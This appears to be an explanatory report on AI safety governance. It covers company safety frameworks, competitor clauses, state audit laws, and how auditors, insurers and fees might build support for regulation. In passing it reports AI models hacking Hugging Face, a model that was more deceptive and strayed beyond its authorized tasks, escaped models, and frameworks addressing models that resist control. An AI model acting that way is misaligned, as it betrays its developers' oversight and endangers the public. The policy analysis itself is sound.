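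In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research center, prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. thezvi is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the abandoned commitments raise the question of whether people can trust the company's word.

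OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first revised it in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new version kept only the "high" and "critical" levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, objects more strongly to the new treatment of unknown dangers, which were a separate category in the first version. OpenAI now proposes to revise the framework once such dangers become known.

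Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The first revision added recommended security levels and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. The second added a threshold for harmful manipulation and covered models that might resist human control in more detail. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework's list of dangers.

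### Clauses about competitors

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

By May 2025 the exception covered ordinary competitors. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small, and promised to publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

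OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described the change more starkly, as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already done so. Google likewise warned in its February 2025 framework revision that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

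Anthropic's current policy reverses the structure. Instead of listing what would release it from a promise, it lists what would bind it:

- If Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
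- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The difference matters most when the facts are unclear. The new promises require least in a close race between secretive companies. Suppose a rival is a few months behind and Anthropic can't tell how safe the rival's models are. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that the rival lacked them. Under the 2026 version, neither promise to delay applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause anyway. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in.

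*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending the rewrite in a personal capacity, responds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might if others didn't make similar commitments. The 2025 footnote did give that warning, but the 2023 emergency exception was much narrower.

#### Why a conditional promise can be stronger

A competitor clause resembles the strategy that sustained cooperation between the two developers, in which each kept the rule only as long as the other did. If one developer kept the rule unconditionally, its rival could break it and get 5 in every period instead of 3, while the careful developer got 0. Outsiders might doubt that the careful developer would accept those losses for long. A conditional promise is easier to believe because it limits the careful developer's losses, and it gives the rival a reason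 to comply.

This works only if the companies can observe one another fairly well. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of appearing to have dropped its safeguards, whether or not it has. The chance that none appears to is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, in the first year and about 46 percent over three years. The company that would profit from relaxing its own safeguards also decides whether the evidence is good enough. Once it relaxes them, the other companies have a real reason to invoke their clauses.

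OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would limit this slide. Two companies that both followed it couldn't weaken each other's safeguards, because neither could justify becoming less careful than the other. Both could still drop to just above the level of a third company that had made no promise. The clause wouldn't deter a competitor that would rather race than cooperate on any terms, yet that competitor could set the standard for everyone else.

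Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, had not yet happened. Its rewrite of its safety framework was therefore a response to a breakdown it expected. In a repeated game, expecting a breakdown can be enough to cause one.

### Whether frameworks bind the companies that write them

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed four lapses, which it still publishes alongside later updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced a specified test without updating the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

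The four lapses Anthropic published sound minor, and publishing them suggests that the company cares at least somewhat about keeping its promises. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included changing or clarifying the rule. After missing a testing deadline by three days, for example, it doubled the interval between tests. A regulator might have made the same decision, but a company that can rewrite its own policy can avoid staying in breach of it, so a good compliance record is less informative.

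*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) graded 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023, using what the companies disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, but a low score may mean that a company did not disclose its security measures, which it might have good reason to keep private. The study is indirect evidence about the companies' own safety frameworks, which differ from these promises.

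#### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

The best evidence of restraint comes from OpenAI in 2026. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company found early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be its first to reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored.

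On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and said the model would need stronger safeguards for release. Four weeks later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

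OpenAI gave up a planned product during a close race, which a skeptic would not expect a voluntary standard to achieve, but it is unclear whether the framework was the reason. The 2025 critique of the Preparedness Framework noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to critical capabilities, and in August 2026 the company itself said that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its authority is also a poor product, and releasing one two months after the Hugging Face hack would have been commercially risky.

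The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The GPT-6.1 decision shows that safety staff can stop a release when there are also commercial reasons for caution. A harder case would be a model that customers wanted and a rival was about to match, and that behaved well in ordinary use but failed a test for catastrophic misuse.

On the day the Reuters report appeared, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company is preparing a framework to codify this. Its improvised response to one crisis would then become a standard that staff could cite in later ones.

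### Staff as a constituency

Safety rules usually lack a constituency because the people they protect don't know that they are the ones being protected. A developer's own researchers are an exception. They understand the risks, can see whether the company is keeping its promises, and are expensive to replace. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

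The signatories addressed the government instead of asking their own employers to slow down. This makes sense if they see the problem as Anthropic does. Forcing one company to pause might only hand its lead to another, while a rule for every company would avoid that problem. The letter also connected employees across companies, which gives them an advantage over staff who can only threaten their own employer.

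Some features of the frameworks protect employees who speak up about safety. Anthropic lets employees report possible violations anonymously, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. After a Vox investigation exposed contract clauses that barred departing employees from criticizing OpenAI, the company dropped them. Without such protections, researchers who saw a company break its promises could be unable to tell anyone.

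These employees may not all defend the existing frameworks. The defense of Anthropic's rewrite shows that people who take catastrophic risk seriously can favor looser promises, and someone can support a common pace for the industry without supporting a particular company's policy. Anthropic is also restricting who sees its most sensitive risk findings as it grows. Two hundred informed employees are enough to expose a serious breach, but management can more easily select and persuade a group of that size than the whole staff.

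### Journalists and the punishment of broken promises

Public criticism could substitute for an enforcer if careless developers lose enough business because of it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have earned more. Developers choose whether to make a safe product or a cheaper unsafe one. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a free but worthless news source, or pay for a reliable one.

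Let b be what a developer gains when a user adopts its product, c the extra cost of safety, q the chance that the reliable source judges a developer correctly, and m the share of users who follow it. Only those users treat safe and unsafe developers differently. They adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so it follows from the model's payoffs that safety pays when

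m(2q − 1)b > c

If b is 100, c is 30 and a source is right 90 percent of the time, developers do better by being safe once 37.5 percent of users follow the source. If the source is right only 60 percent of the time, the left side can't exceed 20, which is less than c, so developers cut corners even if every user follows it. In simulations, da Fonseca and colleagues likewise find that scrutiny can produce widespread safe development, but that cooperation collapses if reporting is too unreliable or if either safety or good information costs too much.

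Their payoffs also imply that scrutiny can undermine itself, because careful developers reduce the demand for the reporting that keeps them careful. Suppose a user gains 10 from a safe product and loses 20 from an unsafe one, and reliable news costs 1. Once more than about 89 percent of developers are safe, users do better to trust everyone than to buy the news. If enough of them do, m falls and developers again benefit from cheating.

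The model leaves out much about how the AI industry works. In it, developers don't race one another, and users who choose well avoid the harm. An AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used the product. The few leading developers also know far more than an outside reporter about what counts as safe. The model fits faulty consumer products better than secret decisions to weaken security.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) models a race in which developers choose whether to join an agreement to act safely, and other developers or a government punish those who join and break it. This can work better than punishing everyone who takes risks, since some fast development is good for society. But the result depends on someone imposing the penalty and on companies not changing the promise after they make it, and voluntary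 frameworks ensure neither.

### From promises to legal duties

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has allowed the state to penalize a large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice agree to write and apply a safety framework.

Larger penalties give developers more reason to comply. In the earlier example, waiting 60 days to release a model cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue about $822 million in sales. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far less than that, so the law has to rely mainly on embarrassment. A European fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the lost sales if the company thought it had more than about a 55 percent chance of having to pay.

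The laws also leave companies considerable control over what they promise. A developer in California may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic replaced its fixed standards less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Making promises enforceable can even discourage ambitious ones, because a company that promises more risks more violations.

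Companies have responded partly by separating their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI 2026) to explain how it complies with SB 53 and the European code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the new one depends on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic also handles some legal requirements in separate documents. Separating the two kinds of commitment lets a company try a stricter voluntary policy without risking a fine for every failure, but regulators may be unable to enforce the commitments the public knows best.

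Codification can still stop a company from dropping a subject entirely. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. The European code, published three months later, covers four systemic risks, according to Maldonado: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A signatory can't remove harmful manipulation from that list by revising its own policy.

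### Preparing the way for law, or holding it off

Voluntary frameworks may have made legislation easier. Companies that already tested their models and wrote reports had less to lose from a law requiring both, and legislators could copy an existing practice instead of inventing one. The California Legislature's finding that major developers already had frameworks supports this reading. The outcome of the two California bills also supports it, since only the less demanding bill, which was built around disclosure and existing practice, became law.

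The same facts are also consistent with companies having offered frameworks so that legislators would ask for nothing stronger. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Yew and Judge (2025) as arguing that technical arguments about safety can steer officials toward voluntary standards, which suit the companies better. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described a similar tactic, in which companies present their own safety policies as the model for regulation.

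Tran and colleagues looked for one form of this influence in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals related to AI. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more evidence than those of other commenters. They contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against companies dominating through public comments alone. It provides little evidence about private meetings, or about the influence of a framework that legislators copy without anyone having to cite it.

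Company safety frameworks may have prepared the way for laws or served as a substitute for them. Both accounts predict that frameworks would come before laws and that the first laws would resemble them, but they differ on what should happen next. If frameworks prepared the way, lawmakers should be able to build on them with little resistance from companies that already comply. If frameworks were a substitute, companies should defend their existing commitments and resist outside standards.

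Evidence since 2025 somewhat favors the first account. California has added audit standards to its original law, and the largest developers have asked for more federal oversight. Anthropic now writes that third parties should decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before release, and for government help to set a common pace.

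But OpenAI also asks for "harmonized frameworks", which could mean either a strong national standard or a mild one that replaces stricter state laws. California moved toward state-written standards in November 2026 more because of a series of escaped models than because of any success of the frameworks. The recommendations for state-written standards would stop companies from writing the rules themselves, so developers' responses to them will be a better test of the two accounts than their support for laws that let them write their own rules.

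## Building organized supporters into a regime

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worried about AI without any law prompting them to. A legislature can also try to create supporters by writing a rule that gives some group an income, faster service or a larger market. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who edited a 2019 issue of the social science journal The ANNALS on designing policies this way, warned that polarization and inequality had made it harder to win acceptance for policies likely to build their own support. Supporters' interests also depend on how they earn their money. An auditor who gets a fee for each report, for example, has a different interest from an insurer who pays for each accident.

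### Auditors and evaluators

Illinois has gone furthest in creating work that depends on an AI safety rule. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The duty starts in January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

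California chose a milder version in September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but developers don't have to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry and bars unregistered people from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to propose a licensing system for auditors.

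In Coate and Morris's model, a company that has retrained its staff for this work will pay to keep the rule that requires it. Some lobbying has started before the work exists. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in the accounting trade press, Germer (2026) urges Congress to add truly independent verification to a federal AI bill. A June draft of SB 813 gave the president of the California Board of Accountancy a seat on a new AI commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Accountants already have professional bodies and lobbyists, so they could defend an audit rule sooner than a new profession could.

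The small number of clients is a serious obstacle, because the auditors with the most reason to defend the rule would also be hurt most by losing a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses limits on how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client, and says that thresholds of 10 or 15 percent may be hard to stay under. If ten developers split their business evenly among three specialist auditors, each client would supply about 30 percent of its auditor's revenue. A large accounting firm would stay under the limit easily because it has thousands of other clients, but AI audits would matter so little to it that it might not fight for the rule.

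### The privacy profession

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is a good test of whether a law can create a profession that protects that law. The GDPR requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer reports to top management, and the employer may not dismiss or penalize them for doing the job.

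The GDPR created work for data protection officers. A year after it took effect, the International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated that 500,000 organizations in Europe had registered one. Several organizations can share an officer, so there may be fewer officers than organizations, but still far more than an AI safety rule for a dozen developers could create.

The profession has a weaker record of defending the law. The International Association of Privacy Professionals describes itself as policy-neutral and doesn't lobby. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen parts of the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, the loudest objections came from digital rights groups such as noyb. Most privacy officers work for companies that the law restrains, so campaigning publicly against loosening it could put them at odds with their employers.

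Germany's privacy officers did organize, but over the narrower question of which companies had to appoint one. The law required an officer at any company where at least ten people regularly processed personal data. In 2019 the government proposed raising the threshold to 20. The officers' professional association opposed the change and lost, though larger companies still had to appoint an officer. As an economist would expect, the officers fought hardest for the clause that required companies to hire them, but that isn't the clause that matters most to the people whose data companies hold.

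The legal scholar Ari Waldman raises a deeper objection in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, arguing that privacy professionals and the companies that sell compliance software often treat the paperwork of privacy law, such as impact assessments and audit trails, as if it were privacy protection. A profession of AI auditors could come to treat paperwork the same way. Clients would pay for documents that satisfy the law at the lowest cost, and auditors would defend the requirement to produce them.

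### When auditors stay honest

The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which auditors were assigned to factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

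Both American audit laws resemble the old Gujarat system more than the new one. Illinois developers hire their own auditors. SB 813 lets a verification organization accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but the company can still hire a different organization the next year. The California agency can end an organization's designation for a conflict of interest or a lapse in integrity, which may help if the agency investigates closely enough to find one.

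*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the audited party pays for most third-party audits of algorithms, and gives its highest grade for independence to auditors whom someone else appoints and pays. Even respected evaluators depend on developers for resources. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and that OpenAI supplied the credits. METR may have been completely candid, but an evaluator that needs the developer's help to investigate can't easily plan an investigation the developer doesn't want.

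An auditor can also be honest and wrong in the same places as its client. If an AI system does the auditing, *Who Audits Whom* warns, it may share the blind spots of a system built on the same underlying model. Suppose the developer's checks and the auditor's checks each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 percent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is

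0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9)

or 5.5 percent, more than five times as much.

Some designers make auditors stake money that they lose if they are wrong. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) models this for add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. Twenty auditors vote on whether a package is malicious, and those on the losing side forfeit a stake worth twice the basic reward. Truthful voting is the only stable strategy in the model. In a simulation with 15 honest auditors and five malicious ones, an honest auditor's holdings grew from 100 tokens to about 189 over 600 rounds, while auditors who were right 80 percent of the time reached about 148.

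The result depends on an honest majority, because the vote decides who was right. If most auditors were lenient, the penalty would punish the strict ones. The result also depends on many auditors looking at the same thing, but a frontier developer would probably hire only one. In addition, a mistake about catastrophic risk might not come to light for years.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, would give private companies a larger role. In Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, she sets out a plan for regulatory markets that she developed with Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic. It works as follows:

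1. The government sets an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. It licenses several competing private regulators and checks that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer under the law must hire one of them and follow its technical requirements.
4. A private regulator whose methods fail can lose its license, and with it all its clients.

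Private regulators are attractive because they could raise capital and hire engineers at salaries a public agency can't match, then compete to find cheaper and better tests. Their whole business would also depend on the law, which makes them promising defenders of it.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield answers that leniency has a limit, because a regulator's market share drops to zero if the government finds that it has failed. She thinks capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators, who can be swayed by campaign money and the prospect of industry jobs. But she says the model's integrity depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the regulators.

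*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to work out what that requires. In the model, a private regulator can be careful, at a cost of 1, or careless, at no cost. A careless regulator detects nothing. Developers can see which kind they are dealing with, and in the case that matters most they behave safely only when the regulator is careful. The government has 1.2 to offer.

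| How the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Only for violations caught | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator missed a violation | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

Paying a regulator for the violations it finds fails because a careful regulator deters developers from committing any. It then earns nothing and stops trying, and the developers start violating the rules again. Under the other scheme, the regulator is paid for deterring violations and loses the payment if it is careless.

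Bova and colleagues assume that the government always discovers what a careless regulator missed. The scheme is much more expensive without that assumption. If the government discovers a share v of the misses and pays g, a careful regulator earns g − 1 and a careless one earns g(1 − v), so being careful is better only when g is greater than 1/v. A government that finds every miss needs to pay just over 1, but one that finds a quarter of them needs to pay more than 4. A state that adopts regulatory markets because it lacks technical staff will therefore be least able to make them work, as Bova and colleagues recognize when they call private and public regulation complements.

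The nearest existing institution is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. It has lasted, but it has no competitors, so its record doesn't show whether competition between regulators leads to better tests or laxer ones. The threat to revoke a license is also less credible when there are few replacements. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its audits of Enron, only four firms could audit the largest companies. In 2005, prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared losing another firm.

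### Insurers

Insurers have a more direct interest in safety, because they pay when things go wrong. The strongest precedent is a dispute over American car safety. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, and in 1981 the Reagan administration canceled the order before it took effect. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by dropping the requirement without good reasons. An organized industry had defended a rule that mainly benefited people who would otherwise be hurt in future crashes, and who couldn't know in advance who they were.

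SB 813 gives AI insurers a small stake in the state's audit standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to those standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case. An insurer could therefore ask for an audit before it sells liability coverage to a developer, and would then want the standards to be rigorous.

But car crashes are frequent and their costs are fairly predictable, whereas AI catastrophes would be rare and could bankrupt the insurer. Insurers handle such risks by capping what they will pay or refusing to cover them. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer bears half a percent of the loss and has little reason to care about the rest. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers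 are therefore more likely to defend rules against everyday failures than rules against the disasters SB 53 is meant to prevent.

### Fees that buy a faster answer

A regulated company is more willing to support an agency that gives it something in return. In the 1980s American drug companies complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to review new drugs, but they resisted paying fees that might only replace tax money. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees that added to the agency's budget for hiring reviewers, and in exchange the FDA would commit to review deadlines.

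A 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, an investigative arm of Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Congress has renewed the fees six times. Companies that once opposed them now negotiate the terms with the agency before each renewal, and have a strong interest in avoiding a lapse that would slow their applications.

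The fees may not fully explain the faster reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in a 2003 *Health Affairs* article that the number of FDA staff mattered more to review times than whether fees or taxes paid for them. Congress could have achieved the same speed with public money, but without the same political support, because companies would have had no stake in the arrangement beyond a general wish for quick reviews.

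The main objection is that the agency comes to depend on the companies it judges. By the early 2020s, fees covered about 65 percent of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. For the first ten years, the law restricted the money to reviewing drugs before approval, so the agency couldn't use it to watch for harm afterward. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. The General Accounting Office found that companies had withdrawn a higher share of new drugs for safety reasons since the fees began, but the size of the increase depended on the years compared.

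#### What an AI developer might pay for

Fees of this kind work only if companies face a wait they want to shorten. In the earlier licensing example, a 60-day wait cost the largest developer about $822 million in sales. If a fifth of that was profit, halving the wait would be worth about $82 million. If five such developers each paid $20 million a year, the agency could employ 250 reviewers at $400,000 each, compared with 36 staff in the EU's inspection unit. Each developer would still pay much less than it gained from the shorter wait.

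But the developer would gain twice as much if the government abolished the wait. Fees can make companies prefer a well-staffed agency to a slow one without making them prefer it to no agency. Drug companies also value approval because doctors and insurers are reluctant to rely on a medicine without it. AI developers would support a regime more firmly if their fees bought something they couldn't get after repeal, such as a certificate that hospitals or government departments required before buying a model.

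Legal protection could serve the same purpose. The first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. Under the enacted law, an audit is only one piece of evidence, and ignoring a standard does not by itself create liability. Dropping the defense keeps the state from protecting the developer of a dangerous model in court, but removes one of the strongest reasons for developers to want the system.

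Disclosure laws such as SB 53 don't require developers to get approval, so a fee would add to developers' costs without getting them a faster decision. A 2025 draft of AB 1405, published by Legiplex, instead proposed charging auditors an enrollment fee to pay for the registry. That would fund the registry but give developers no reason to defend it.

### Benefits first, limits later

Governments can also postpone the painful part of a policy until somebody stands to profit from it. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Meckling et al., 2015) makes this argument about carbon pricing. An immediate carbon price hurts companies that are already organized, while the companies it would help may not exist yet. Subsidizing wind and solar power first creates companies that can then support a carbon price. Germany, for example, guaranteed high prices for renewable electricity years before the EU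 began charging power plants for emissions in 2005.

California provides some evidence that the new companies will fight to keep the policies that benefit them. In 2010 oil refiners paid for a ballot measure to suspend the state's 2006 climate law until unemployment fell. Clean-technology investors and environmental groups outspent the refiners, and about 62 percent of voters rejected the measure. Many of those voters would probably have supported the law anyway. Similarly, places that subsidize renewable power may adopt carbon prices because their voters care about the climate, regardless of which policy comes first. The American clean-energy credits also failed to build enough support to protect the credits themselves.

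#### The ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought restrictions for years. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when strict regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when controls seemed likely again. That year the American industry's main lobby began to support international limits, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

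The treaty then became stricter. It had first required a 50 percent cut by the end of the century, but by 1992 its members had agreed that rich countries would end production by 1996. Each new limit enlarged the market for substitutes. The pattern recurred when some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. American chemical companies that had developed newer replacements supported an amendment to restrict those substitutes, and the Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, a rare bipartisan vote on climate.

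Historians disagree about how much profit explains DuPont's reversal. Its announcement came days after a panel of scientists reported new evidence of ozone loss, and the company also feared lawsuits and separate national rules. The advice to build the industry first also fits poorly with the order of events, because DuPont resumed serious research when it expected regulation, and for that reason. A credible threat of limits may have helped create the substitute, and this effect may have been as large as the substitute's role in making the limits acceptable.

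#### Whether AI safety has a substitute product

CFC controls won allies because customers who could no longer buy CFCs had to buy substitutes, often from the same companies. The closest AI equivalent to a substitute is a safer model, and a developer with better safety methods could gain from a standard its rivals can't meet. But a chemist can distinguish a CFC from its substitute in a laboratory, while the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Rivals may also copy a safety method within months, ending the developer's advantage and its reason to lobby for the standard.

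Businesses that build products on other companies' models are another possible source of support. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where these businesses bear the cost of accidents. The developer may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value of safety improvements, and a minimum standard raises investment. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice might therefore welcome a rule that made the developer fix the problem. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but excludes catastrophic risks. The agency's support would also have limits, because a very strict standard could lower profits enough to drive the developer out of the market.

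Supplying computing power for safety monitoring might be more lucrative. OpenAI's extra monitoring in 2026 used roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored. If a law required that level of monitoring for $100 billion worth of computing, it could create up to $20 billion in demand for chips and data centers. Nvidia and the cloud companies would then profit from a safety rule, as DuPont profited from ozone controls. This is speculative, and the approach would fail while chips were scarce, because Nvidia could sell everything it made without the rule. The rule might also add to public anger about data centers.

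California and Illinois have in effect begun a different sequence, starting with disclosure, which costs little, and then moving toward audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard. Illinois delayed its audit requirement until 2028, which gives auditors time to hire staff and developers time to prepare. The delay also gives opponents two sessions of Congress to override the law before any auditor depends on it.

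### Callander's two remedies

To counter the industry's growing power, Callander suggests two ways to keep its success in the market from turning into success in politics.

The first is to give authority over AI to an independent agency early, before the industry is strong enough to block it. Once Congress has created an agency, opponents usually need 60 votes in the Senate to abolish it. Callander asks how finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after them. He prefers a new agency dedicated to AI, because companies can look for the friendliest regulator when existing agencies have overlapping powers, but he would accept clearly assigning the job to an existing agency. He also advises legislators to think about whether lawyers, economists or engineers will run the agency.

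The bureau's later history is less encouraging than his example suggests. Congress created it in 2010 and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators couldn't cut off its money in the annual budget. In February 2025 the Trump administration's acting director ordered its staff to stop almost all work. That July, Congress cut the limit on its funding nearly in half. The cut was part of the same budget law that ended the clean-energy credits, and that law needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The bureau still existed, as one would expect from Callander's argument about the 60-vote rule, but it did far less.

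California's legislators considered a version of this remedy and dropped it. The June draft of SB 813 would have created a seven-member standing commission to write safety standards, with seats for large AI businesses, small AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, the attorney general and the head of the accountancy board. Technology trade associations opposed the bill. The enacted law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency instead. An earlier version had passed the state senate by 31 votes to 7, and the final one passed by 37 to 0. Other changes may have won over some opponents, but legislators evidently found an independent commission one of the easier things to give up.

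Callander's other remedy is to keep the sources of political power from concentrating in the same companies. Regulation could separate the parts of the industry with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most sympathetic public image. He thinks this goal could influence whether rules should apply to developers of large models or to the businesses that build applications on them. Rival parts of the industry might then lobby against each other and, in doing so, reveal useful information about the technology.

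Banking offers the best precedent. From 1933, the Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial banks, which take deposits, from investment banks, which trade and issue securities. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2012 that this had restrained the industry's political power, because commercial banks, investment banks and insurers had different interests and their lobbying tended to cancel out. The separation lasted until 1999, though regulators had been weakening it for years. Zingales's explanation is plausible, but it draws on one country's history, and the law's long life could easily be explained in other ways.

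A legislature that can't pass an AI safety rule over the industry's objections is unlikely to be able to break up Google, which makes chips, runs data centers, trains models and sells applications to billions of people. The industry also split politically in 2026 without regulators' help, when Anthropic and the main donors to Leading the Future paid for opposing campaigns. That division depends on the beliefs of a few executives and could end with a change of management, so a legal separation would last longer.

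### Strength of evidence

The table ranks the features by how well experience in other fields supports the claim that they create lasting defenders.

| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | What supporters are paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
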